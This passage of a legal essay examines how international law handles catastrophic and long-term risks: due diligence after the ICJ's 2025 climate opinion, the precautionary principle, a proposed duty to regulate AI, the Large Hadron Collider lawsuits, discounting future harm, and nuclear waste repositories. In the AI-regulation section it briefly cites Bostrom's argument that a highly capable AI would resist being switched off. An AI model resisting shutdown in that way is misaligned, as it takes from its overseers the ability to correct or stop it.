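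That reasoning might help with risks that accumulate, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, because the judges also told states to assess the cumulative effects of their actions. But a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover nuclear deterrence, because a year of deterrence that passes safely leaves no measurable trace like the one emissions leave in the air.

The judges called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because the danger is beyond dispute, affects every state and is urgent. A state must have laws and administrative procedures designed to cut emissions deeply and rapidly, and a means of enforcing them. These rules must bind private companies as well as public bodies. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted a similar rule the same year for harm to areas beyond national jurisdiction. Under that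 rule, the standard also varies with the probability and degree of risk.

The judges relied heavily on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, and treated them as the best available science. They said every state must meet a more demanding standard when generally recognized evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. States must also actively seek the information they need to judge a risk, so a rich government cannot protect itself by choosing not to investigate. A state that lacks the means to investigate may have an excuse.

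This makes the opinion a weaker precedent for other catastrophes than its language suggests. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they can hardly deny in court what those summaries contain. No comparable body assesses the risks of engineered pathogens. A court applying the stringent standard to them would first have to settle the kind of scientific dispute that governments had largely settled about the climate before the hearing. It would be easier to apply the general rule that the required effort rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm.

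As in 1996, the judges noted that they cannot legislate, this time quoting a 1974 judgment that a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". They could apply the duty of prevention to a new danger because the duty already existed, but they could not create a licensing system or a ban on the ground that the world will soon need one. They left future cases to decide when the science became good enough for particular states to be at fault.

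### Whether the duty extends beyond the environment

The ICJ has developed the duty mainly through environmental disputes, but a pandemic may kill millions of people without damaging the environment in the usual sense. The 2001 articles also cover harm to persons and property, but they are not binding in themselves. Whether customary law is equally broad is one of the questions now before the International Law Commission, which added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to prepare the reports (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025).

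Her first report, dated March 2026, surveys the use of due diligence since the late nineteenth century. The Commission's members debated it in July and disagreed on basic points. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, noted that several states had told the ICJ that due diligence is an independent duty that extends beyond the environment and applies even to harm below the "significant" threshold. He suggested a narrower approach, which would treat the rule against harming other states as the broad foundation, prevention as its environmental form, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. He also warned his colleagues against copying environmental rules into fields where they may not fit.

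The broader reading would be more useful for catastrophic risks, since it would cover a dangerous laboratory or a cyberattack without any argument about whether the harm was environmental. But it could also make the rule so general that governments would dispute its meaning in every case. Oyarzábal wanted a closer study of what a state "ought to have known". He thinks this test becomes stricter as states acquire better technology. According to Ridings, the General Assembly's legal committee will begin discussing the report on 26 October 2026, and governments have been asked for examples of their practice.

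### Human rights law and imminent danger

The human rights bodies that Druzin and colleagues recommend as a forum have usually looked for a danger that is close in time and threatens particular people. The leading test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police would have been at fault only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to the life of an identified person.

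The test makes sense for policing, since officers cannot guard everyone against every possible crime, but it works badly for technological risks. In 1995, residents of Tahiti complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that French underground nuclear tests threatened their lives. The committee rejected the complaint because the residents had not shown that the tests had already affected their rights or were about to do so.

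Human rights judges have accepted less specific warnings in cases about dangerous installations. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it, about two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the state had violated the right to life. The court did not require a warning about any particular victim, because a state must regulate hazardous activities to protect anyone they may endanger. This obligation is close to the duty of prevention, although the danger in this case was immediate and well documented.

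Climate cases have loosened the test further. In 2022, the Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated Torres Strait Islanders' rights to their homes and culture by failing to protect them from the effects of climate change. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because the islands might not become uninhabitable for ten to fifteen years, which left Australia time to act. Under the duty of prevention, that interval would be a reason to start protecting the islanders. The European Court went further in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), accepting that an "imminent" threat in a climate case may mean one that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, though it kept an element of closeness in time.

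### A certain danger and a disputed one

Two imaginary cases show how differently the two bodies of law work. In the first, a government plans to seal radioactive waste in a shaft near its border. Engineers in both countries agree that the containers will corrode in about a hundred years and that groundwater will carry the waste into the neighbouring state.

The duty of prevention applies in full because the government knows of the harm, the harm is significant, and the site is on its own territory. The government must assess the project, notify its neighbour and use better containers if it reasonably can. Its strongest defence would be that somebody could replace the containers in sixty years, when the work may be cheaper. This might be reasonable if the shaft stays open and money is set aside for the work. If sealing the shaft makes later repair impossible, effective prevention is possible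 only now, even if the leak is far in the future. A human rights complaint would probably fail, because no living person could show an imminent danger.

In the second case, a laboratory plans to modify a virus next month. Half the experts put the chance of a global pandemic at 1 in 1,000, and the other half put it at 1 in 1 billion. The simple average is about 1 in 2,000, which is low but would be enough for Article 2 if the pandemic would be disastrous. A court might instead ask which group was better informed, and it could easily conclude that the claimant had not proved the risk.

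The procedural duties are clearer. The ICJ says that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", a test that forms part of the precautionary approach. The government would therefore have to assess the experiment before allowing it, and notify other states if the assessment confirmed a significant risk. It is much less certain whether the government must also stop the experiment. Under human rights law, the danger is close enough in time to qualify, but a complainant would have to show that it is real.

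### Whether the limit is time or knowledge

The duty of prevention has no cut-off date for future harm. The ICJ said in 2025 that states must consider the risks that current activities may pose in the future, "including in the long term". It had made a similar point in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had pleaded necessity, a rule that excuses a state for breaking an obligation if it did so to escape a grave and imminent peril. The court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable, but rejected Hungary's defence because the perils it feared were uncertain.

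The formal limit on the duty is therefore what a state knows about the danger. Distance in time still matters because states usually know less about harms further in the future, though their knowledge declines faster for some dangers than for others. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, and nobody can say who will live near it then, but the physical facts may be enough to require a safe design for storing radioactive waste. When a technology's danger depends mainly on how people choose to use it, a government may have good evidence for only a few years ahead.

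Under the 2001 articles, the duty also covers only activities that a state or company is planning or carrying out, so it does not apply to a technology that nobody is planning to build. Once a laboratory draws up plans, the state must assess the risks, even if no prototype exists yet. The assessment can still come too late if the research itself is the dangerous step, because a published method cannot be withdrawn.

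## Precaution when the probability is unknown

The duty of prevention depends on what a state knows about a danger, so it is weakest where experts disagree about whether the danger exists. The precautionary principle addresses that case. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

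The precautionary principle is narrower than "better safe than sorry". It applies only when someone has identified a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and it rules out only one reason for inaction, the lack of full scientific certainty. A government may still reject a measure because it would not work or because a cheaper one would work as well.

In an individual opinion attached to the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, Judge Charlesworth wrote that prevention focuses on "risk" and precaution on "uncertainty". Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, quotes her as placing the two on a continuum. Prevention applies to a chemical plant whose valves fail at a known rate, for example, and precaution to a new organism that nobody has released, at least until someone has studied how it spreads.

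### A permission, a duty or a burden of proof

Lawyers use the name "precautionary principle" for three rules of very different strength.

The weakest form of precaution permits a government to restrict an activity before the evidence is conclusive. This matters when another rule, such as one in a trade agreement, would otherwise forbid the restriction. In 2001, in a dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. A state could defend a ban on a risky technology in the same way, but this form of precaution doesn't require any state to impose one.

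A stronger version of precaution is a duty to act despite the uncertainty. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a former ICJ judge, thought it could mean this.

The most demanding version of precaution reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry out an activity must show that it is safe. In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, the UN General Assembly said that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would be harmless. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, defended the reversal on the practical ground that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. But in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ held that, although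 a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, it did not reverse the burden of proof.

The outcome of a case can depend on which version of the precautionary principle applies. In the earlier example of a laboratory that plans to modify a virus, if the principle only permits precaution, the government may stop the work or ignore it. If the principle imposes a duty, the government must at least investigate and take proportionate measures. If it reverses the burden of proof, the laboratory must prove that the virus cannot cause a pandemic, which it may never be able to do.

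### What courts have made of the principle

International judges long avoided deciding whether precaution was binding law. In 2006, a WTO panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a principle of general or customary international law.

The main advance came in 2011, when the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issued an advisory opinion on the obligations of states that sponsor companies to explore or mine the deep seabed. The judges saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not say that it already was. They also made precaution part of due diligence, so a sponsoring state must act if there are "plausible indications" of risk.

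The ICJ adopted that test in 2025 but did not declare precaution a separate rule of customary law. In paragraph 161 of its opinion, the judges listed precaution, equity and sustainable development among the "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying other rules. They added that such principles are not standalone obligations within the climate treaties. Under customary law, precaution helps determine how much care the duty of prevention requires, so a state that ignores a plausible warning breaches that duty rather than a separate rule of precaution.

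Charlesworth complained that her colleagues had not explained how precaution applies to the climate. She preferred a 2024 opinion in which the law of the sea tribunal explained how precaution bears on environmental impact assessments. Lalonde warns that governments may use the vagueness to claim that they face only potential harms, and so owe only a loose duty of precaution, when the science shows that the harms are highly probable.

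### The argument that states must already regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* contains the fullest attempt to build a duty against human extinction on this principle. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument has four premises:

1. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle binds all states.
3. The principle applies outside environmental law.
4. It requires states to do something definite.

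If all four are true, states already have an obligation to regulate AI, even if they never sign a treaty about it.

*The risk is not zero.* In a 2022 survey, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, more than a third of researchers who work on language processing thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher, but its footnote also cites a separate survey, so the two figures may not describe the same people. Opinions alone would be weak evidence, but the paper also describes a mechanism, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

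John McGinnis, a critic of such regulation, replies that there is no consensus that AI poses an existential risk. That is true, but it does not refute a claim that the risk is above zero. However, almost any new activity could conceivably lead to disaster, so a risk above zero is too low a threshold. The seabed judges' test of "plausible indications" is better. An explanation of how the harm could occur, together with warnings from many specialists, would probably meet that test, although no international court has had to decide this.

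Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle of law and so binds all states, citing treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, the sea and biodiversity. These treaties show that precaution is widely accepted in environmental law, but extending that conclusion to international law as a whole needs more support. A few months after their article appeared, the ICJ described precaution as a guide to interpretation, which weakens any claim that precaution binds states by itself. The ICJ's description weakens their human rights argument less, because that argument uses precaution to interpret the right to life, which already binds states.

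The precautionary principle extends beyond the environment. Some treaties on chemicals and genetically modified organisms use precaution to protect health, and a WTO agreement lets governments adopt provisional food-safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. European Union judges have applied the principle to health and consumer safety generally, but they were interpreting EU law. However, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law applies only to the environment.

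The three lawyers answer that environmental law has always aimed to protect people, and that the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. This is a good reason for states to extend the precautionary principle to AI, but not evidence that they have done so. Human rights law helps somewhat, because the right to life is not limited to environmental threats. The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on that right says states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if no one dies. But the committee endorsed precaution by name only in a passage about the environment, and its general comments are not binding.

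The duty to regulate hazardous activities, which the European Court of Human Rights applied in a case about an Istanbul rubbish tip, includes licensing, supervision and continuing assessment of the risks. In 2001, in a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and Britain that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about the risks. These are real obligations, but each government can choose its own measures to meet them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* leaves the form of AI regulation to later work. It favours keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand the dangers, but concedes that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support.

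If a court accepted the other premises, a government that never examined the danger could therefore be in breach, while one that passed a weak licensing law might not be. The argument is strongest against doing nothing, and it does not yet establish which systems a state must forbid.

### Whether precaution forbids every choice

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes his complaint that the principle threatens to be paralysing because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

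Suppose a gene-editing method might cure a fatal disease but might also help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. People may die from the pathogen if the government allows the method, or from the disease if the government bans it. A principle that forbids any choice with a serious possible harm therefore forbids both. Officials can follow the principle only by ignoring one of the dangers, and they may ignore the disease because it is familiar, while the pathogen is new and frightening. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make a similar complaint about AI, warning that precaution would limit innovation and slow economic and social progress.

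Sunstein himself confined precaution to potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, a rule he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. In such cases he accepted a large margin of safety, provided that regulators achieve it at the lowest cost. Druzin and colleagues use this principle to answer critics of AI regulation who cite Sunstein. They also point out that Principle 15 refers to "cost-effective" measures, which means measures that reach a goal cheaply, whether or not the goal is worth its cost.

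The narrower principle must define "irreversible" as a loss from which humanity as a whole cannot recover, because death from an untreated disease is also irreversible for the patient. This definition lets a government distinguish between the two choices about gene editing. Patients would die waiting under a mistaken ban, which would be terrible, but the government could still lift it, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

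Precaution again leads to paralysis when both acting and not acting could end in catastrophe. A plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might prevent extreme warming or might disrupt rains that billions of people depend on. In 2025 the ICJ told states to use "prudence and caution" when a technology meant to prevent harm poses further risks. This is sensible advice about how to use such a technology, but it doesn't settle whether to use it.

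### Two rules for the same decision

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the decision rule. Suppose that a new technology will save 1 million lives if it is harmless and kill all 8 billion people if it is not. A ban saves nobody and kills nobody. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the average number of lives gained by allowing the technology is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 million − *p* × 8 billion

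A government that decides by expected value allows a technology if its expected value is above zero. Under the maximin rule, the government instead chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Average lives gained by allowing | Expected value favours | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −79 million | Ban | Ban |
| 1 in 1,000 | −7 million | Ban | Ban |
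| 1 in 10,000 | +200,000 | Allow | Ban |
| 1 in 1 million | +992,000 | Allow | Ban |
| Zero | +1 million | Allow | Allow |

The expected-value calculation favours precaution if the probability of catastrophe is above about 1 in 8,000. For a technology with no track record, nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, so an official can obtain either result by choosing between two equally defensible guesses. The result depends just as much on how the loss is valued. If the loss is a thousand times greater because it includes people who would have been born later, the threshold falls to about 1 in 8 million.

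Because maximin ignores probabilities, it gives the same answer whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion or one in two, but the opposite answer if the chance is zero. It seems to avoid guesswork, but the whole decision then depends on whether the catastrophe is possible. This is why the weak premise that the probability is not zero can appear to justify a strong conclusion.

Maximin is also easy to defeat. If a ban had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to extinction, because the technology would have stopped some future plague, the expected loss from that possibility would be less than a hundredth of one life. But banning the technology and allowing it would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin would give no reason to prefer either.

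Supporters usually add a threshold to prevent this. A Lawfare article on AI regulation reports a widely held view that maximin may be justified under uncertainty when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. The threshold excludes the imaginary plague, but deciding which risks are trivial requires a judgment about probability.

### The attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider

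Judges faced this problem in 2008, when opponents tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border. Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii. According to *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, they feared the collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The defendants were CERN, the European organization that runs the collider, and several American bodies, including the Department of Energy.

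CERN's physicists answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider's beams, without destroying it. However, anything that cosmic rays create would usually fly off into space, whereas a collider could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The physicists therefore also pointed to the survival of very dense stars, which would have trapped even the fast particles. A court ruling on the danger would have had to judge whether that argument was sound.

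No American court got that far. In *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted the US government's motion to dismiss on 26 September 2008. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported her conclusion that American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine. According to Tan, writing for a law journal's website, the government argued that CERN was responsible for the collider and that any American duty of oversight had arisen in the late 1990s, too long ago for a lawsuit. It also argued that Sancho had alleged no injury personal to him, because the feared event could affect him only by destroying the whole world. On that reasoning, nobody could sue over a danger to everyone, even though a town's residents could sue over a danger to their town.

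Wagner lost his appeal in August 2010. The judges held that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the collider, according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). By then the machine had been colliding particles at record energies for about five months.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the merits that year, when it rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to act against the experiments. The court held that a claimant must explain at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the harm, even if the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth. She had relied mainly on a general mistrust of the laws of physics. The ruling prevents a simple use of maximin, since a claimant cannot win merely by alleging an enormous loss. It gives less guidance for disputes in which qualified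 scientists disagree.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains why the usual American test for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts an activity while a case proceeds, fails here. The test has a judge compare the hardship on each side. An injunction would have idled thousands of workers at CERN, while a black hole would have killed everyone. That harm is so great that it tends to outweigh the hardship of an injunction even after the judge discounts it heavily for being improbable. The decision therefore depends on the physics, and the hearing may take place ten days after the lawsuit is filed. Expert witnesses only partly help, because most people qualified to testify work in the field whose members want the experiment to go ahead.

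The version of the precautionary principle applied would have mattered more than the choice of court. A version that only permits precaution would have let France or Switzerland halt CERN's collider if they doubted its safety. A duty to investigate plausible dangers would have required a safety assessment, which CERN had already published. A reversed burden of proof, under which CERN had to prove the collider safe, might have stopped it permanently, because physicists can present evidence that a danger is extremely unlikely but cannot prove that its probability is zero.

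A court can decide whether a safety assessment was independent enough even if it cannot evaluate the physics. For example, most of the scientists who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked at CERN, although a committee that included outside scientists reviewed it.

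## How law weighs harm that is centuries away

A government may be certain that a danger is real and still have to decide how much to spend now to prevent harm in the year 3000. Governments have four main ways of deciding:

- They discount the harm, so that a later loss counts for less than a present one.
- They apply the same safety limit to every generation.
- They assess the harm up to a cut-off date and ignore anything later.
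- They prohibit the activity without weighing its costs and benefits.

Discounting and cut-off dates are found mainly in national regulation. Arbitrators discount a company's lost future profits when they award compensation, but no general rule of international law sets a discount rate for harm to later generations. Treaties on nuclear liability limit when victims may claim, but they do not set how far into the future a government must consider harm.

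Treaties more commonly use prohibitions and equal limits. A prohibition protects people in the distant future without anybody putting a value on their lives. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, makes no exception for a weapon whose benefits seem to outweigh its dangers. But states usually accept a ban only on something they can do without, and a ban cannot remove a danger that already exists. If every nuclear reactor closed tomorrow, governments would still have hundreds of thousands of tonnes of spent fuel to look after.

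### Discounting money

To discount a future loss, officials ask how much they would have to invest today to have that sum when the loss occurs. The formula is:

PV = B / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here B is the future loss or benefit, r is the yearly discount rate, t is the number of years and PV is the present value. The choice of rate has little effect on the present value of a loss next year, but it greatly changes the present value of a loss a thousand years away.

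| Discount rate | $1 trillion lost in 100 years | $1 trillion lost in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion | $916,000 |
| 2% | $138 billion | $2,500 |
| 3% | $52 billion | 15 cents |
| 7% | $1.2 billion | less than a trillionth of a cent |

An official who applied a 3% rate strictly would refuse to spend one dollar today to prevent a trillion-dollar loss in a thousand years.

In the United States, the discount rate has changed with the administration. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. Its 2003 guidance used rates of 3% and 7%. In 2023 it lowered the default rate to 2%, after proposing 1.7%, as Xie records in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump then revoked the 2023 guidance and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have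 Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The standard rates in 2026 are therefore 3% and 7% again, although the 2003 guidance lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

The change could decide whether a long-term measure goes ahead. A $100 billion programme that prevents a $1 trillion loss a century from now is worth its cost at a discount rate of 2% but not at 3%.

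Other federal decisions use other discount rates. The rate for water projects in fiscal year 2026 was 3.25% (Federal Register, 2026). In March, OMB (2026) published rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, in a memorandum that excludes regulatory analysis.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build the discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

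r = δ + η × g

- δ (delta) is *pure time preference*, the discount that applies to something merely because it happens later.
- g is the yearly *growth* in average consumption, or roughly how fast people are getting richer.
- η (eta) is *aversion to inequality*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, the dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

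The growth part of the rule is based on fairness. If our descendants will be much richer than we are, taking a dollar from us to give to them is like taxing the poor to help the rich. Someone who cares more about equality should therefore discount the future more, as long as future people will be richer.

The British economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed climate policy for the UK government in 2006, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. His American critic William Nordhaus preferred values closer to 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which give 5.5%. At Nordhaus's rate, a trillion-dollar loss in a century is worth less than $5 billion today, about a fiftieth of Stern's figure. Much of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions came from these numbers. *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature* (Lawrence, 2022) cites a survey published in 2018 as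 evidence that most economists now support low rates for climate policy.

### Whether to discount lives

The formula gives the same answer whether B is a sum of money or a number of deaths. At a 3% discount rate, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a hundred years from now, and 8 billion deaths, about the world's current population, would count for less than one death today if they happened about 770 years from now.

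The best argument for discounting lives is that money spent saving them now could be invested to save more later. Suppose a government can save one life for $10 million. If it invests the money at 3% instead, it will have $192 million in a century, enough to save 19 lives at the same cost per life. An official who gave every life equal weight would therefore wait. The official in charge a century later would have the same reason to wait, and nobody would ever be saved. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes this paradox.

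But the argument works only if someone actually invests the money and later governments spend it on saving lives. It is also about the best time to spend a fixed sum, and is no reason to think that a later death matters less.

Another common argument for discounting future harm is that medicine will improve. Doctors in 2500 may be able to cure cancers caused by radiation. An analyst can account for that possibility directly by lowering the estimate of expected deaths. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it gives less weight to every distant harm, including those that no doctor could treat.

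If a government does not discount future benefits at all, a small benefit to each of a thousand generations could justify almost any sacrifice by the present one. The government can avoid this by openly limiting how much it asks of living people, which is easier to defend than treating later deaths as unimportant.

The basic objection to pure time preference is that a person's date of birth matters no more, morally, than their place of birth. People may be impatient about their own lives, but discounting over several centuries applies one person's impatience to another person's death. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" and left it out of his main calculation.

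In *Against future generations*, the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys argues that a common way of talking about future generations, which includes discounting, distracts governments from urgent responsibilities to people alive today. This is a fair warning about climate politics, but it applies less to a danger whose victims will nearly all live later.

### When the future may be poorer or empty

The Ramsey rule lowers the value of future losses mainly on the assumption that people will grow richer. A catastrophe could make our descendants poorer than we are, and the growth term would then raise the value of a future loss.

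Suppose η is 2, and leave out pure time preference. If people in a hundred years are certain to be ten times as rich as we are, a dollar is worth a hundredth as much to them, so a $1 trillion loss counts as $10 billion today. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe will leave them half as rich as we are. In that case a dollar would be worth four times as much to them as to us. The average weight is:

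0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.409

The same loss now counts as $409 billion, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely bad future. An analyst who uses only the most likely growth rate will leave that future out.

The Ramsey rule does not work for extinction, because it compares small changes in what people consume, and extinction would end all income and consumption. An analyst would have to value the lost lives directly and decide whether to count people who would otherwise have been born.

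Extinction can also enter the calculation through pure time preference. Stern defended his 0.1% rate as an allowance for the yearly chance that humanity will not survive. This makes sense for a sea wall, which is useless if there is nobody left to protect. Applying the same allowance to a measure against extinction would be circular, because the measure is meant to reduce that chance.

### Equal limits in the Joint Convention

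Lawmakers have looked furthest ahead when dealing with radioactive waste, and the main treaty on the subject does not discount. The *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997), whose full title also covers radioactive waste, entered into force on 18 June 2001, according to the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*. It contains two clauses on future generations. Each party must take appropriate steps to:

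- "strive to avoid" actions with "reasonably predictable impacts" on future generations greater than those it permits for the current generation; and
- "aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on future generations".

The clause on impacts sets the same limit for future generations as for people alive today. If a regulator would not allow a certain dose of radiation today, it should not plan for people in 5,000 years to receive it, however small the present value of their illness. The words "reasonably predictable" restrict the clause to effects that experts can foresee, such as a slow leak into groundwater.

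The clause on burdens concerns money and work as well as radiation. Spent fuel can be stored safely at the surface for a long time, but every generation has to guard it, repair the building and pay for both. Deep burial relieves them of most of this work and expense. The two clauses can conflict, because sealing a repository early reduces the burden on later generations but makes a faulty container much harder to reach.

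Both clauses are weak as law. A state has to take appropriate steps to "strive" or "aim", so one that tried and failed has probably complied. The treaty requires a safety assessment for the period after a repository closes, but it leaves the criteria to the national regulator and does not specify how many years the assessment must cover. It excludes military waste unless a state chooses to include it or transfers it permanently to a civilian programme. Parties report to one another at meetings held at least every three years. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 108-5* describes this process as an exchange of views through which states can learn from each other.

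Even this treaty allows some weighing of costs and benefits. For waste that earlier governments disposed of badly, a state must ask whether the reduction in radiation would justify the cost of intervening. But the treaty bars parties outright from licensing shipments of spent fuel or radioactive waste for storage or disposal south of latitude 60° South, the region around Antarctica.

A rule that later generations face no more risk than living people accept works better for a leak than for a risk that accumulates. If living people accept a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, a government could impose the same yearly chance on every later generation without exceeding the limit, but the cumulative chance of war would keep growing.

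### Yucca Mountain and the 10,000-year limit

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site to study for a national nuclear waste repository. The repository was designed to hold up to 70,000 tonnes. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the safety standard. The Department of Energy, which would run the repository, had to show a reasonable expectation that a hypothetical neighbour with typical local eating and drinking habits would receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the waste. That is about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources.

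The EPA applied this limit to the first 10,000 years. For the period after that, the department had to calculate the highest dose anyone would receive, but no limit applied to the result.

Congress had told the EPA to base its standard on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government. The Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It thought the geology of the site would be predictable for about a million years, and that the greatest danger might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, as the containers failed. Under a 10,000-year limit, a regulator could approve a container that lasts only 11,000 years. The Academy recommended measuring compliance at the time of greatest risk.

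The EPA had serious reasons for the cut-off. It doubted that computer models of such distant periods were reliable enough for licensing decisions. It already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials, and many foreign repository programmes used the same period. It also thought a shorter period would make engineers concentrate on things they could control, such as the design of the repository.

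Nevada and several environmental groups challenged the limit. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck it down in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) because the EPA had disregarded the findings on which the law required it to base the rule.

The court ruled that the EPA had disobeyed a statute, and told the agency to follow the Academy or ask Congress for permission to depart from it. It did not decide that people living 10,000 years from now have a right to protection, or that cut-off dates are always unlawful. The judges said the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons. Without the instruction from Congress, Nevada would have had to show that the cut-off was arbitrary, a claim the court did not need to decide.

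The case could go ahead because Ed Goedhart, a member of two of the groups, lived 18 miles from the site and feared for his community's groundwater. Radiation might not reach the water for thousands of years, but the court accepted that burying the waste so close to his home was itself a sufficient harm. The opponents of the Large Hadron Collider did not have a neighbour in a similar position.

### A million years with two limits

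In 2008 the EPA replaced the standard with one that kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after disposal (EPA 2008). Somebody living 12,000 years from now could therefore lawfully receive almost seven times as much radiation from the waste as somebody living 5,000 years from now.

The looser limit after 10,000 years looks like a breach of the Joint Convention's idea of equal limits, but it is not plainly higher than what governments permit today. International radiation guidance recommends that members of the public receive no more than about 100 millirem a year from all regulated sources together, while the 15 millirem limit was a stricter one for this repository alone. The later limit also partly restores the cut-off date, because the agency still treated the period after 10,000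 years as too uncertain for the stricter rule.

Yucca Mountain holds no spent fuel, so neither limit has yet protected anyone from buried waste. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and funding stopped soon afterwards.

### Finland's repository

Finland has come much closer to burying its used nuclear fuel. On 22 October 2026 its government licensed the company Posiva to operate a repository called Onkalo on the island of Olkiluoto. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) calls it the first used fuel repository in the world to receive an operating licence.

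The nuclear regulator, STUK, must inspect the facility and approve its start before Posiva can begin, and the company has given no date, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026). The licence runs to the end of 2070 and covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, as the Spanish news site OKDIARIO reports in *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). Burial is expected to continue until the 2120s, so a later government will have to extend the licence. After burial ends, Posiva will fill and seal the tunnels, and the fuel will pass to the state.

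Each canister has an iron core inside five centimetres of copper, which resists corrosion. Workers will lower it into a hole about 430 metres underground and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and closes the gap between the metal and the rock. If one barrier fails, the others should still slow the escape of radioactive material.

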